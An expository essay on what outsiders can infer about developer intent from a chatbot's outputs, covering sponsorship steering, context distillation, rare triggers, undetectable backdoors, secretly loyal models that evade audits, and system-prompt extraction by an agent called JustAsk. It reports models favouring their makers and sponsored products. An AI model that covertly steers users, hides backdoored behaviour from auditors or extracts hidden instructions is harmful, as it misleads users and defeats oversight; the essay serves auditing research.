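# Inferring Developer Intent from a Black-Box Model's Outputs

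## What an outsider can observe, and what counts as intent

People who use or study AI chatbots often try to work out, from the answers alone, what the company behind a chatbot told it, trained into it or meant it to do. Most of them have only black-box access. They can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but they can't see its weights (the numbers that training sets), its training data or its hidden instructions. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) contrasts this with white-box access to the model's inner workings and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and records of how the company built the system. Most direct evidence of intent requires outside-the-box access, which outsiders rarely get.

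In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) give a good example of an answer that invites suspicion. They showed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post about a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to resolve a billing issue, and asked how they should change their actions towards the company. The answer advised making no significant change and keeping the subscription.

Anthropic may have trained the model to protect its reputation. Or the training data may have included text by Anthropic's own staff, who speak well of their employer, and nobody thought about complaints. The model might also go just as easy on any company with a slow support desk, or it might have replied more harshly if asked the same question again. Finke and Casper addressed the last two possibilities by putting 206 negative news stories to 21 models from seven companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic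 and OpenAI treated their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies' (p < 10⁻⁵), but models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such tendency. Finke and Casper write that the experiments reveal nothing about the cause, which could be deliberate design, a by-product of choices made for other reasons, or a tendency that arose in the model without the developer putting it there.

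### What shapes an answer on its way to the user

The developer is the company that trains a model, and the provider is the company that serves it to users. These may be different companies, and sometimes there are several providers, such as when one firm hosts the model and another builds an app on it. For example, a retailer's shopping assistant may run on a model that the retailer rents.

Training shapes much of a model's answer long before anyone asks the question. In pretraining, the model learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The developer chose and filtered that corpus, but countless people wrote it, mostly with no thought of the model. The filters don't always do what their designers wanted. *From Bias to Positionality* (Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues, 2026) cites C4, a web corpus whose filters were aimed at harmful content but in practice removed African-American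 English and LGBTQ text. In post-training, the developer trained the model on example answers and then on comparisons in which human raters or another AI model marked the better of two answers. The developer runs this stage but leaves most of the individual judgements to the raters and judge models. A provider may add its own fine-tuning.

The provider's software may choose which model answers a question. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends conversations to reasoning models when it detects signs of acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025) that the routing happens message by message, so the model can change during a chat.

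The model then receives more than the user's question. The system prompt comes first and tells the model how to behave, and users normally don't see it. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes these prompts as a stack, in which the developer's instructions take precedence over those of the business that deploys the model, which take precedence over the user's message. Each contributor typically sees only its own part, and in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the whole. The software may also insert memory, which consists of notes from the user's earlier conversations. The user supplied that material, but the provider's system selects what to keep. Retrieved web pages come from third parties, and a search component run by the provider or a supplier selects them. The retailer's own catalogue may enter the same way.

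The hosting provider controls the serving software, which runs the model. To save money, the provider may quantize the model, or store its weights at lower precision, without telling anyone. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released, and found that the outputs of 11 followed a different distribution. The last stage is the output filter, a separate check, usually the provider's, that can block or replace a draft answer.

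Murray-Rust and colleagues add that these layers change at different speeds, since corpora change slowly while a provider can change a system prompt quickly. An overnight shift in a chatbot's answers therefore suggests a change to a late layer or a new model behind the same name, though the shift alone doesn't show which.

An outside tester sees only the outputs of a whole system, and which system that is depends on how the tester accesses it. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent identical shopping questions to ChatGPT's consumer website and to its API, the interface that software developers use, a fraction of a second apart. On average, the two shared only 12.0% of the web domains they displayed as sources. For Google's Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. The researchers could not confirm that both ChatGPT routes used the same model, so the gap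 cannot be attributed to a single cause, but an API test is clearly poor evidence of what shoppers see. Still, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs, because it lets the auditor choose the inputs, try situations that have not yet come up, and observe the actual system instead of reading a description of it.

### One answer is one draw

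A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens when it is low and spreads it out when it is high. A program called the decoder then draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Small early differences can change the rest of the answer. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations. A model's output distribution is the probability of each possible answer to a given input, and any one answer is a single draw from it.

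A genuine screenshot of a whole conversation shows that an answer is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how common the answer is. On a service with millions of users, a one-in-ten-thousand reply turns up many times a day, and people post the odd replies. Researchers also select examples, for honest reasons. Finke and Casper chose the Claude answer above as an illustration because, of that model's replies about Anthropic, it was the most favourable relative to their statistical model's prediction.

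The shopping audit shows how much answers to the same question can vary. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked each of 117 questions three times and measured the overlap between answers as the number of products two answers shared divided by the number of distinct products across both. The overlap between repeated answers was 0.421 for Google's AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. The true figures are somewhat higher, because "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" counted as different products. ChatGPT's overlap with itself did not differ significantly from its overlap with AI Overviews, so an observer who compared one answer from each and found different phones would learn almost nothing about the two systems.

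A model can have a steady preference despite this noise. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) put 207 questions per topic to GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and each assistant recommended its top-ranked brand or entity in 70 to 76% of responses on average. An outsider has to repeat and reword questions to detect such a preference.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder always take the highest-scoring token. This removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee identical answers, because servers process requests in batches, and the batch can affect the arithmetic. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B's answer to a fixed prompt differed from the original from the 58th token on when run in a batch of eight, but matched it in batches of 32 and 128. The example used only one prompt, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Outsiders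 usually can't control the batch, or the live web pages and stored memories that feed into a consumer product.

### Four levels of claim

Suppose the retailer's assistant keeps recommending kettles by Norvane, a fictional brand that we will assume is well known. A critic who says "they rigged it" is making four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Level | Claim about the shopping assistant | Evidence that would support it |
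|---|---|---|
| Difference | It recommends Norvane more often than a stated reference does | Many repeated requests to both |
| Mechanism | A particular component, such as the system prompt, causes the excess | Changing that component and nothing else |
| Decision | Someone chose to have Norvane favoured | The instruction itself, change records, testimony |
| Purpose | They chose it in order to earn commission | Contracts, internal messages, testimony |

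A difference has to be measured against a reference. Murray-Rust and colleagues complain that talk of bias usually leaves the reference unstated, and the kettle case shows why that matters. If the assistant picks Norvane 60% of the time, that is high compared with a 20% market share, but unremarkable if the same rented model also picks Norvane 60% of the time without the retailer's prompt and catalogue. The bare model is the baseline here, and that result would suggest that the preference did not come from the retailer.

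Researchers have demonstrated several mechanisms that would produce this behavior. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave models a system prompt for a travel assistant that mentioned sponsorship deals with certain airlines. Ten models with downloadable weights recommended a sponsored flight, at roughly twice the price of the alternative, in 46.9% of trials on average, with a range of 17% to 81% across models. A similar line about Norvane in the system prompt would explain the kettle recommendations.

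Ordinary training might also lead a model to favor particular brands. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, questioned 102 models and found that they tend to name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand and Brooks when asked to recommend one. In three training pipelines whose developers publish the model after each stage, the probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one rose by 11 to 24 percentage points during preference training, which uses comparisons between answers. Yet when Parikh searched 260,000 comparisons used for one of these models, looking for requests for advice in the relevant product categories, the recommended brand appeared in the preferred answer only three times. Parikh suspects, but isn't sure, that the models picked up the general taste of the AI judges that rated the answers.

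Norvane may instead win because it is famous. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had models choose among ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. One brand was real and nine were fictional, and the models chose the real one in all 670 trials.

These mechanisms involve different decisions. Somebody has to write a sponsorship line. With preference training, somebody chose the data and the judge model but not the brand, and it's quite possible that nobody at the company ever thought about kettles. Only the sponsorship line is steering, meaning a deliberate step by a developer or provider to push outputs in a chosen direction.

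Even the full text of an instruction may not reveal its purpose. "Prefer Norvane where suitable" might reflect a commission, a low rate of returns or surplus kettles. Asking who gains is an unreliable way to infer the purpose. Parikh found that Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers when asked to recommend an AI assistant, against 15% for other companies' models, which looks like self-promotion. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did.

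Intent can also exist without any visible difference. When the user in Maier and colleagues' test first asked for a neutral comparison table, the ten models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0%, even though the sponsorship line was still in the system prompt. An auditor who phrased requests that way would have cleared a system that its operator was trying to steer.

### Purpose, side effect, bug and unauthorised act

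Even if an investigator traces the Norvane recommendations to something the retailer's staff did, there are several possible explanations of what the staff intended.

If the managers' purpose was to favour Norvane, they would count it as a failure when the assistant stopped doing so, and they would fix it. A manager might instead tell the assistant to prefer items that can arrive the next day, knowing that Norvane is the only brand in the nearest warehouse. Norvane's lead would then be a side effect that the manager foresaw and accepted, and the manager would lose nothing if another brand took over.

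If the manager gave the same delivery instruction without checking which brands it would help, the side effect went unnoticed. Unnoticed side effects seem to be common in AI systems because the components interact in ways that are hard to predict. Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models with descriptions of 50 demographic groups and found that moving a description from the user's message to the system prompt increased bias in the outputs. A programmer could make that move just to tidy up the code. Training can also have unexpected effects. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a reward meant for a "Nerdy" personality left ChatGPT with a habit of mentioning goblins.

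A bug is a departure from what the makers specified. Suppose the price field for Norvane is blank and the ranking program, contrary to its specification, reads the blank as zero and ranks Norvane as the cheapest kettle in the shop. The shopper sees the same result as with the delivery instruction, which worked as written but had a consequence that nobody looked for.

Finally, an employee with a stake in Norvane might add a line to the system prompt without approval. That line reflects a decision and a purpose, but they are the employee's, and the company may disown them. Companies have an obvious interest in this account, so it is worth checking who could edit the prompt, whether anyone had to review the change, and how long it stayed in place after the first complaints.

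The right label can change over time. Once the managers hear complaints about Norvane and leave the system unchanged, the effect is no longer unnoticed. If they leave it unchanged because Norvane pays well, it becomes hard to call the effect a side effect.

### Who makes these inferences

Users constantly infer a developer's intent from a model's outputs, often because of a personal grievance. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* covers paying customers who accused the company of secretly switching them to inferior models. They were right about the switching, since OpenAI had begun to route sensitive conversations to other models, but they disputed its purpose, which OpenAI described as extra care for people in emotional conversations. Users can also check outputs against a developer's public promises. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, for example, lists "answer independence"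 among its advertising principles and states that ads do not influence the answers. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) analyzed 1,309 system prompts and surveyed 109 users, who overwhelmingly wanted transparency and meaningful control over such prompts.

Journalists tend to start from a single striking answer and need to know whether it is typical before they ask the company to explain it. Researchers can collect the thousands of answers needed to find out, but they usually can't make a company explain anything. After testing companies' models, Finke and Casper could only invite the companies to study and report on their own practices.

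A business that builds on a rented model can often stop at the first level, because its product may break if the provider has swapped or compressed the model, whatever the provider's reason.

Regulators may need to go further, and they have better tools for it. In August 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires its provider to address systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Consumer authorities in the EU and the US also pursue deceptive advertising. An authority investigating the Norvane kettles could show the tilt with a few hundred test purchases, and would then want the retailer's contract with Norvane.

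## Why different causes can produce the same outputs

A few hundred test purchases can establish that a shopping assistant favours Norvane kettles. More purchases will measure the preference more precisely, but past some point they won't help explain it. Two systems built in different ways can give every answer with the same probability, and then no number of questions will tell them apart. Other systems differ only on inputs that a tester is unlikely to try. When a tester does find odd behaviour, its value as evidence of steering depends on how often it also appears in models that nobody steered.

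### A prompt and a set of weights can be equivalent

Suppose the retailer's assistant runs with a system prompt s that contains the line "prefer Norvane". Write p(y | s, x) for the probability that it gives the answer y when the conversation so far is x. The developer then trains a second model, which has no system prompt, to copy the first. If the training works perfectly, the second model's output distribution p′ satisfies

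p′(y | x) = p(y | s, x) for every x and every y.

An outsider who questions one of these systems without knowing which gets no evidence from the answer, because both systems were equally likely to give it. This remains true when the outsider chooses each new message based on the earlier replies. The probability of a whole transcript is the product of the probabilities of its replies, so it is the same for both systems, however long or clever the questioning. Even asking the model to repeat its instructions doesn't help. If the prompted model would recite the Norvane line, the second model recites it just as often, even though the line is no longer in a prompt.

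Researchers call this kind of training context distillation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed it because a prompt takes up space in the model's limited input and wastes computation. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) generalised the method by letting the copy work from a different prompt instead of none. In *Prompt Baking* (2024), Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues adjust the weights to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

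D = Σ_y p(y | s, x) · log [ p(y | s, x) / p′(y | x) ]

D is zero only when the two distributions match. The procedure often took as little as five minutes. Developers have ordinary reasons to use it, since long prompts slow a service down and cost money, but *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also mentions that a prompt left in place may expose sensitive instructions to users.

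Real distillation only approximates the equation. Bhargava and colleagues trained a copy of a model to follow an instruction to always be sad without seeing it in the prompt. The copy's likelihoods for whole answers closely tracked those of the prompted model (r² of 0.96 or higher). Across several instructions, the copies performed to within 8% of the prompted originals. A copy can also outperform the prompted model. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a small Llama model classified harmful content with 30.7% accuracy unprompted and 69.5% with a system prompt. After distillation, it scored about 83% without the prompt.

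Part of the reason is that training covers a finite sample of inputs and leaves the model's behaviour on all others to chance. The usual training leaves out inputs that put the original prompt back in front of the user's question. When Wang and colleagues tested such inputs, accuracy dropped in 8 of 14 configurations, and the prompt often overturned answers that the model had got right without it. In some of Bhargava and colleagues' tests, repeating the prompt instead strengthened its effect. Wang and colleagues also blame finite model capacity, limited training steps and the shortcut of comparing only the most likely tokens.

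These imperfections are of limited use to an outsider, because noticing that a copy falls 8% short of the original requires having the original. An outsider who knows the underlying model, can download it and has a good guess at the prompt could run the prompted version and compare the outputs. But most outsiders have access to only one endpoint and don't know what a faithful copy would have answered.

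The equation also doesn't show how p′ came about. A model whose weights favour Norvane may have had an instruction distilled into it, or it may have picked up the preference from AI judges, as Parikh suspects happened with running shoes. The two routes are very unlikely to produce exactly the same distribution, but the outsider has neither version to compare against and sees only that the assistant picks Norvane 60% of the time.

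### Conditions that testers rarely meet

The retailer might also favour Norvane only for some customers, such as people shopping from a wedding list. Say that a fraction q of a tester's messages meet the condition, and that the behaviour always appears when they do. The chance that n random messages all miss the condition is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 10,000 messages on average (q = 1/10,000), a tester who sends 1,000 messages has a 9.5% chance of seeing it. To raise that chance to 95%, the tester needs about 30,000 messages. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, approximates the number needed as ln(1/η)/q, where η is the chance of a miss that the tester will accept. By the same arithmetic, a tester who sees nothing unusual in 1,000 messages can rule out (at 95% confidence)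 only behaviours that occur in more than about 3 messages per 1,000.

Users send far more messages than testers do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. A condition that occurs once in ten thousand messages would come up about 100,000 times in a billion.

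The calculation above is optimistic because a single sighting may not be enough. If the assistant recommends Norvane to 60% of ordinary shoppers and 90% of wedding shoppers, one wedding shopper being recommended a Norvane kettle doesn't show that the groups are treated differently. The tester would need dozens of wedding shoppers to detect the gap.

Moreover, q depends on who is asking. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with hardly any snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. He models this with one trigger rate for the tester's inputs (ε) and another for the users' (δ), and proves that any estimate of the harm users face must, for either the safe or the unsafe model, have an average error of at least

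(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

after m random tests, where L is how much worse the outcome is when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take a trigger in 1 of 10,000 test messages but half of real ones, with L = 1. After 1,000 tests, the best possible estimate is still off by 11 percentage points on average for one of the two models.

Jones and colleagues found a method that works somewhat better than waiting for the behaviour to appear. Each query has its own probability p_i of producing the behaviour, often tiny but not zero, and the chance of at least one occurrence in n queries is 1 − Π(1 − p_i). They measured these probabilities on a small set of queries and extrapolated from the ten largest. In tests of whether Claude models would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information, they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were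 within a factor of ten of the true value. The method seems promising for failures whose probability varies gradually across queries. It would probably miss an on-off rule like the wedding list, because if none of the 900 queries mentions a wedding, there is nothing to extrapolate from.

A tester can improve the odds by guessing the trigger. Someone who suspects wedding lists will send only wedding messages, which raises q to 1. Srivastava shows that such guesses don't help in the worst case. If the trigger inputs are scattered as if at random, each query has the same chance ε of hitting one however the tester picks it, so m queries succeed with probability at most mε. A retailer seeking commission wouldn't scatter its triggers like that, because it wants many real customers to meet them, and conditions that suit a business are easier to guess. But guessing one part of the secret may not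 help if detection depends on another. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour a certain politician, and five standard questioning techniques had a detection rate of 0% unless the auditor knew which politician.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some triggers can't be found by guessing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm wants to be able to sell approval to any applicant later without the bank finding out.

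The firm can do this with a digital signature scheme, which computers use to check that a software update came from its maker. A secret key produces signatures, and a public key checks them. Without the secret key, it is computationally infeasible to produce a valid signature for even one new message. The firm builds the check into the model and treats small details of each application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest. For practically every application, the check fails and the model decides as usual. When a paying customer submits an application that the firm has adjusted, the check succeeds and overrides the model's decision.

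Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm with query access to both the clean model and the backdoored one can find an input on which they differ. Obtaining some doctored applications would not help the bank produce new ones, because old signatures don't help anyone forge new ones.

The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe these exist, though nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the auditor's computing power is limited, since an auditor with unlimited computing power could try every possible signature. Finally, it assumes that the trainer deliberately writes the mechanism into the model, since it doesn't arise by accident.

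The result has limited implications for someone trying to infer intent. Ordinary shoppers will never produce a valid signature by chance, so a backdoor of this kind cannot explain why an assistant recommends Norvane to the general public. But a clean audit cannot establish that a model is clean, because no amount of testing can show that nobody holds a key.

Access to the weights makes a backdoor easier to find, though researchers are still studying how much. Anyone who reads the bank's model in full may well spot the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from someone who reads the weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that those constructions cover only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that they were not tested on a real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically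 Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that later work extended the idea to language models but remains far from practical. Their own backdoor works in deeper networks, and even unlimited computing power could not reliably detect it in the weights, but the networks must meet several restrictions, including a first layer of fixed random numbers.

A defender has a better chance against backdoors that an attacker installs only by slipping mislabelled examples into the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if a model can learn the trigger rule from such examples, so can a defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule that was too hard for the defender to reconstruct was also too hard for the attacker to install. The result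 mostly helps developers and auditors with deeper access, because an outsider with only outputs has no weights and usually no labelled triggers.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) points out a symmetry that I think gets at the heart of the matter.

Suppose an attacker replaces a model's original function with a backdoored one. If nothing constrains the attacker's choice, either function could have been the original, so no defence can work. Similarly, a model's outputs alone don't show which version its developers intended.

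### From a behaviour to a probability of steering

Outsiders still have to decide what to believe, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to do it. Let S stand for deliberate steering and B for the behaviour someone observed:

P(S | B) = P(B | S) · P(S) / [ P(B | S) · P(S) + P(B | not S) · P(not S) ]

Suppose that one retailer in ten deliberately steers its assistant towards a brand. That 10% is the prior, the probability of steering before anyone looks at the outputs. Suppose also that 80% of steered assistants show a strong preference for one brand, but so do 40% of unsteered ones, because some brands are famous and ordinary training produces preferences. Out of 1,000 assistants, 100 are steered, and 80 of those show a strong preference. Of the 900 unsteered assistants, 360 also show one. A critic who concludes from such a preference that the retailer steered the assistant is therefore right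 in 80 cases out of 440, or about 18%.

Suppose the assistant does something stranger, such as reciting a sentence from Norvane's trade brochure whenever kettles come up. If 80% of steered assistants do this but only 1% of unsteered ones do, then 80 steered assistants and 9 unsteered ones recite the sentence, and the probability of steering rises to 90%.

A steered assistant is equally likely to show either behaviour. They differ as evidence only because a general tilt towards a well-known brand has many innocent explanations, while a particular sentence from a particular brochure has few. The likelihood ratio, P(B | S) / P(B | not S), is 2 for the tilt and 80 for the brochure sentence. For equivalent systems, such as the prompted model and its perfect copy, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at the prior.

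| Prior probability of steering | After the general tilt (ratio 2) | After the specific oddity (ratio 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 45% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 50% | 67% | 99% |

Asking the same question a thousand more times doesn't improve the ratio. It makes the tester surer that the tilt exists, but the 40% of unsteered assistants that share the tilt would keep showing it too. A second, independent kind of evidence does improve the ratio. Two independent clues with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 4, which raises a 10% prior to 31%.

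People tend to leave out how often unsteered models produce the same outputs, and the rate can be surprisingly high. Lamerton and Roger ran their most informed audits on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both before and after training it to be loyal. The original model produced loyal-looking outputs in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the loyal version. With 20 audits of each, the gap may be partly luck, but anyone who had tested only the loyal version would have taken those outputs as a sign of loyalty.

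If a tester looks for 100 unrelated oddities, each present in 1% of unsteered models, an unsteered model has a 63% chance of showing at least one. A tester should decide what would count as suspicious before looking, or check the finding on fresh questions and other models. Even a real oddity may have a specific cause that nobody intended, as with ChatGPT's goblins.

Priors are harder to estimate. An outsider could start from how often companies in a similar position have been found steering, although that count misses any cases that never came to light. They could then raise the estimate for contracts, commissions or earlier conduct, and lower it for public promises that would be damaging to break or a scheme that would need many employees to keep quiet. Two reasonable people may well end up at 1% and 50%, and the table shows that seeing a general tilt will leave them about as far apart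 as before.

The developer's purpose is even harder to infer. When the same "prefer Norvane" line could serve either of two purposes, the outputs are equally likely under both (a likelihood ratio of 1), so only evidence from outside the outputs can favour one of them.

### Comparisons that change one component

The prompted model and its perfect copy are indistinguishable to anyone who can only ask questions. They come apart as soon as someone can change the system. Delete the system prompt, and the first model loses its preference for Norvane while the second keeps it. This is the logic of a controlled comparison: run the system with and without one component, hold everything else fixed, and attribute the difference in outputs to that component. For the Norvane line, the effect is

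P(Norvane | line present) − P(Norvane | line absent)

with the same model, catalogue, settings and questions on both sides.

Outsiders can seldom compare a finished product's model before and after post-training, but they can do so with models whose weights are public. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared 12 such checkpoints from before and after post-training, using a neutral prompt and one that asked for citations. It used 42,845 answers to estimate how often the models made up citations.

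| | Neutral prompt | Prompt that asks for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 9.04% | 0.77% |
| After post-training | 34.18% | 73.70% |

Asking for citations reduced fabrication in models without post-training but more than doubled it in models with post-training. A researcher who tested the prompt only on the first group would have recommended it. From a baseline of 9.04%, the prompt alone lowers the fabrication rate by 8 points and post-training alone raises it by 25. Adding these effects would suggest a rise of 17 points, but the two together raise it by 65. When components interact like this, it makes little sense to attribute a share of the result to the prompt, and a tester has to try the combinations. Post-training also combines data, raters and methods, so the comparison can't show which of these increased fabrication.

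An outsider testing a closed product fully controls only the input. Lamerton and Roger trained a model to favour one politician, then took the questions they had used to draw out this loyalty and swapped in four other politicians. The loyal behaviour appeared in 18% of answers for the favoured politician and 4 to 8% for the others. A swap like this shows that the name makes the difference, rather than a general willingness to endorse extreme acts, but it doesn't show whether the name matters because of a prompt, fine-tuning or the original training corpus.

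Sometimes the provider changes a component itself, and an outsider with records from before can use the change as an experiment. Say the retailer's assistant recommended Norvane 30% of the time in March and 60% in April. A new version of the rented model could explain that, and so could a glowing review in the press. A second shop that rents the same model serves as a control. If its rate went from 30% to 35% over the same month, then about 25 of the 30 points are peculiar to the first retailer:

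(60 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 25

The subtraction works only if the two shops' rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and it can't separate changes that the retailer made on the same day. If the retailer rewrote its prompt and its catalogue in one release, the 25 points measure their combined effect. If it later restores the old prompt but keeps the new catalogue, and the rate falls back to 30%, that points to the prompt. All of this requires answers saved before the change, because outsiders can't query a version once the provider has replaced it.

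## Recovering hidden instructions from a model's answers

Prompt recovery means obtaining a hidden system prompt, or an approximation of it, from a model's outputs. An outsider who could read the retailer's system prompt wouldn't need months of saved answers to find the Norvane line. To recover a prompt, an outsider can either ask the model for its instructions or collect its ordinary answers and work out which instructions would have produced them. Both methods reliably produce a text, but checking whether that text is accurate is much harder, because a language model can write a plausible system prompt for a kettle shop whether or not it has one.

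### Asking the model

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, JustAsk, that questions other models about their instructions. The agent chooses among 28 ways of asking, keeps a record of which ones work on each model, and gets 20 attempts. The researchers tried it on 41 commercial models and reported a 100% success rate.

For most of these models they had no true prompt to compare with, so they measured agreement between attempts instead. A separate program turned each recovered text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two texts A and B is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

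sim(A, B) = (e_A · e_B) / (‖e_A‖ ‖e_B‖)

A value of 1 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Zheng and colleagues averaged two such similarities, one between repeated uses of the same approach and one between different approaches, and counted an average of at least 0.7 as success. They chose 0.7 after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The pass rate depends heavily on this threshold, since 73.2% of the models would have passed at 0.80 and only 46.3% at 0.85. The paper is unclear about how much agreement it measured. Its full results table gives both similarities for all 41 models, but the caption says that only two models have a recorded score for repeated attempts.

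The score is based on the idea that a model making things up would probably give a different answer each time, but a model can also invent the same answer every time. In the paper's worked example, two approaches yield similar descriptions, in different words, of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant that declines harmful requests. The researchers call the similarity of 0.891 a successful extraction with high confidence, but almost any commercial assistant would describe itself this way, with or without a prompt.

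Some of the recovered text is real. xAI publishes the system prompt of its Grok models, and the version JustAsk recovered from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the published one. The recovered text included details that are hard to guess, such as the markup around a policy section and information about a subscription product. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the researchers compared their text with prompts that others had obtained by decompiling the software. The two versions of the instructions for a file-exploring helper agent had a similarity of 0.94 and contained the same ban on creating, modifying or deleting files. JustAsk also scored 0.872 on Google's Gemini CLI and 0.671 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, two coding tools with public source code.

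These checks show that asking can work when there is a prompt to find. They say less about the other targets. Grok was the most forthcoming of the 41 models, and the only one whose answers reproduced actual prompt text. The researchers sorted the recovered texts into three tiers of quality:

| Tier | Share of models | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | 2% | Actual prompt text with its markup |
| Strong | 29% | Detailed structure, specific rules and priorities |
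| Weak | 68% | Basic identity and generic principles |

For about two thirds of the models, "success" meant a generic self-description. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that their score measures agreement rather than accuracy when no public prompt exists.

In conversations with models whose prompts the researchers knew, agreement and accuracy correlated at 0.94, which is evidence that agreement tracks accuracy. But those models all had prompts, so this test didn't measure agreement when there was no prompt to recover. The known prompts were also quite generic, because the researchers built them from what the models had said about themselves earlier in the study, with headings like helpfulness, safety and honesty. A model that ignored such a prompt and described its usual habits would still have produced something fairly close to it. Even so, the text recovered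 from Claude Opus 4.5 had a similarity of only 0.600 to its known prompt, while the same model's agreement score in the main test was 0.874.

### When there may be no prompt to recover

JustAsk reached its targets through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' APIs. Companies write long system prompts for their consumer apps, but API customers generally write their own. If the customer leaves the prompt blank, the model may receive no hidden instructions. A model asked for its instructions in that case can still produce what looks like a system prompt by describing the tendencies it learned in post-training.

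I think the most serious objection to the study's headline result is that some of the targets may have had no hidden prompt to recover. Six of the 41 were community fine-tunes, and it is hard to see who would have written a secret prompt for a hobbyist's model. When JustAsk questioned Claude Opus 4.5, the model shared its general principles but denied having a verbatim document and expressed doubt about the reliability of its introspection. The researchers recorded this as a partial result and later extracted what they called comprehensive patterns in a longer conversation. If the API supplied no prompt, the denial was correct and the later text described something else.

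Models' answers about their identity may also reflect hidden instructions. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compared models on their public websites with models reached through APIs. Through the API, a version of ChatGPT that was supposedly identical to GPT-4o gave confused answers about its identity, particularly when the question assumed that it was Claude. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar confusion. A likely explanation is that the websites' system prompts included the model's name and the API calls did not.

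In JustAsk's tests, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Six never gave the right one, and three corrected themselves when shown information about the API endpoint. Some answers depended on how the agent asked. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, identified its maker correctly under one approach, but claimed to be a DeepSeek model under three others and GPT-4 under a fifth. Yet the paper's results table lists "identity" among the components recovered from all 41 prompts. A company that names itself in a system prompt is unlikely to get its own name wrong, so the models that named the wrong developer were probably not repeating a system prompt.

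The wrong names tend to be famous ones. OpenAI was the most common false answer in JustAsk's tests, and *STEMMA* (2026), a study of how consistently models identify themselves, found that most mistaken models claimed to come from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to text from leading models in the training data. A developer could have added that text deliberately to copy a competitor, or a web crawl could have picked up chatbot transcripts. The wrong name is about equally likely either way, so it does little to show whether a developer secretly trained its model on a competitor's outputs, although people sometimes treat it as proof.

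A tester can check how readily a downloaded model invents a prompt by running it with a blank system prompt and asking the same questions. If it still produces a fluent set of instructions, only details missing from this baseline are evidence of a real prompt. Zheng and colleagues report no such baseline. For a model available only through an API, the tester can't be sure that nothing is added to a blank prompt, but can compare the retailer's assistant with the same model called directly. A line about Norvane that appears only in the retailer's version is much stronger evidence of a real prompt than a line about being helpful.

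### What models can report about their own training

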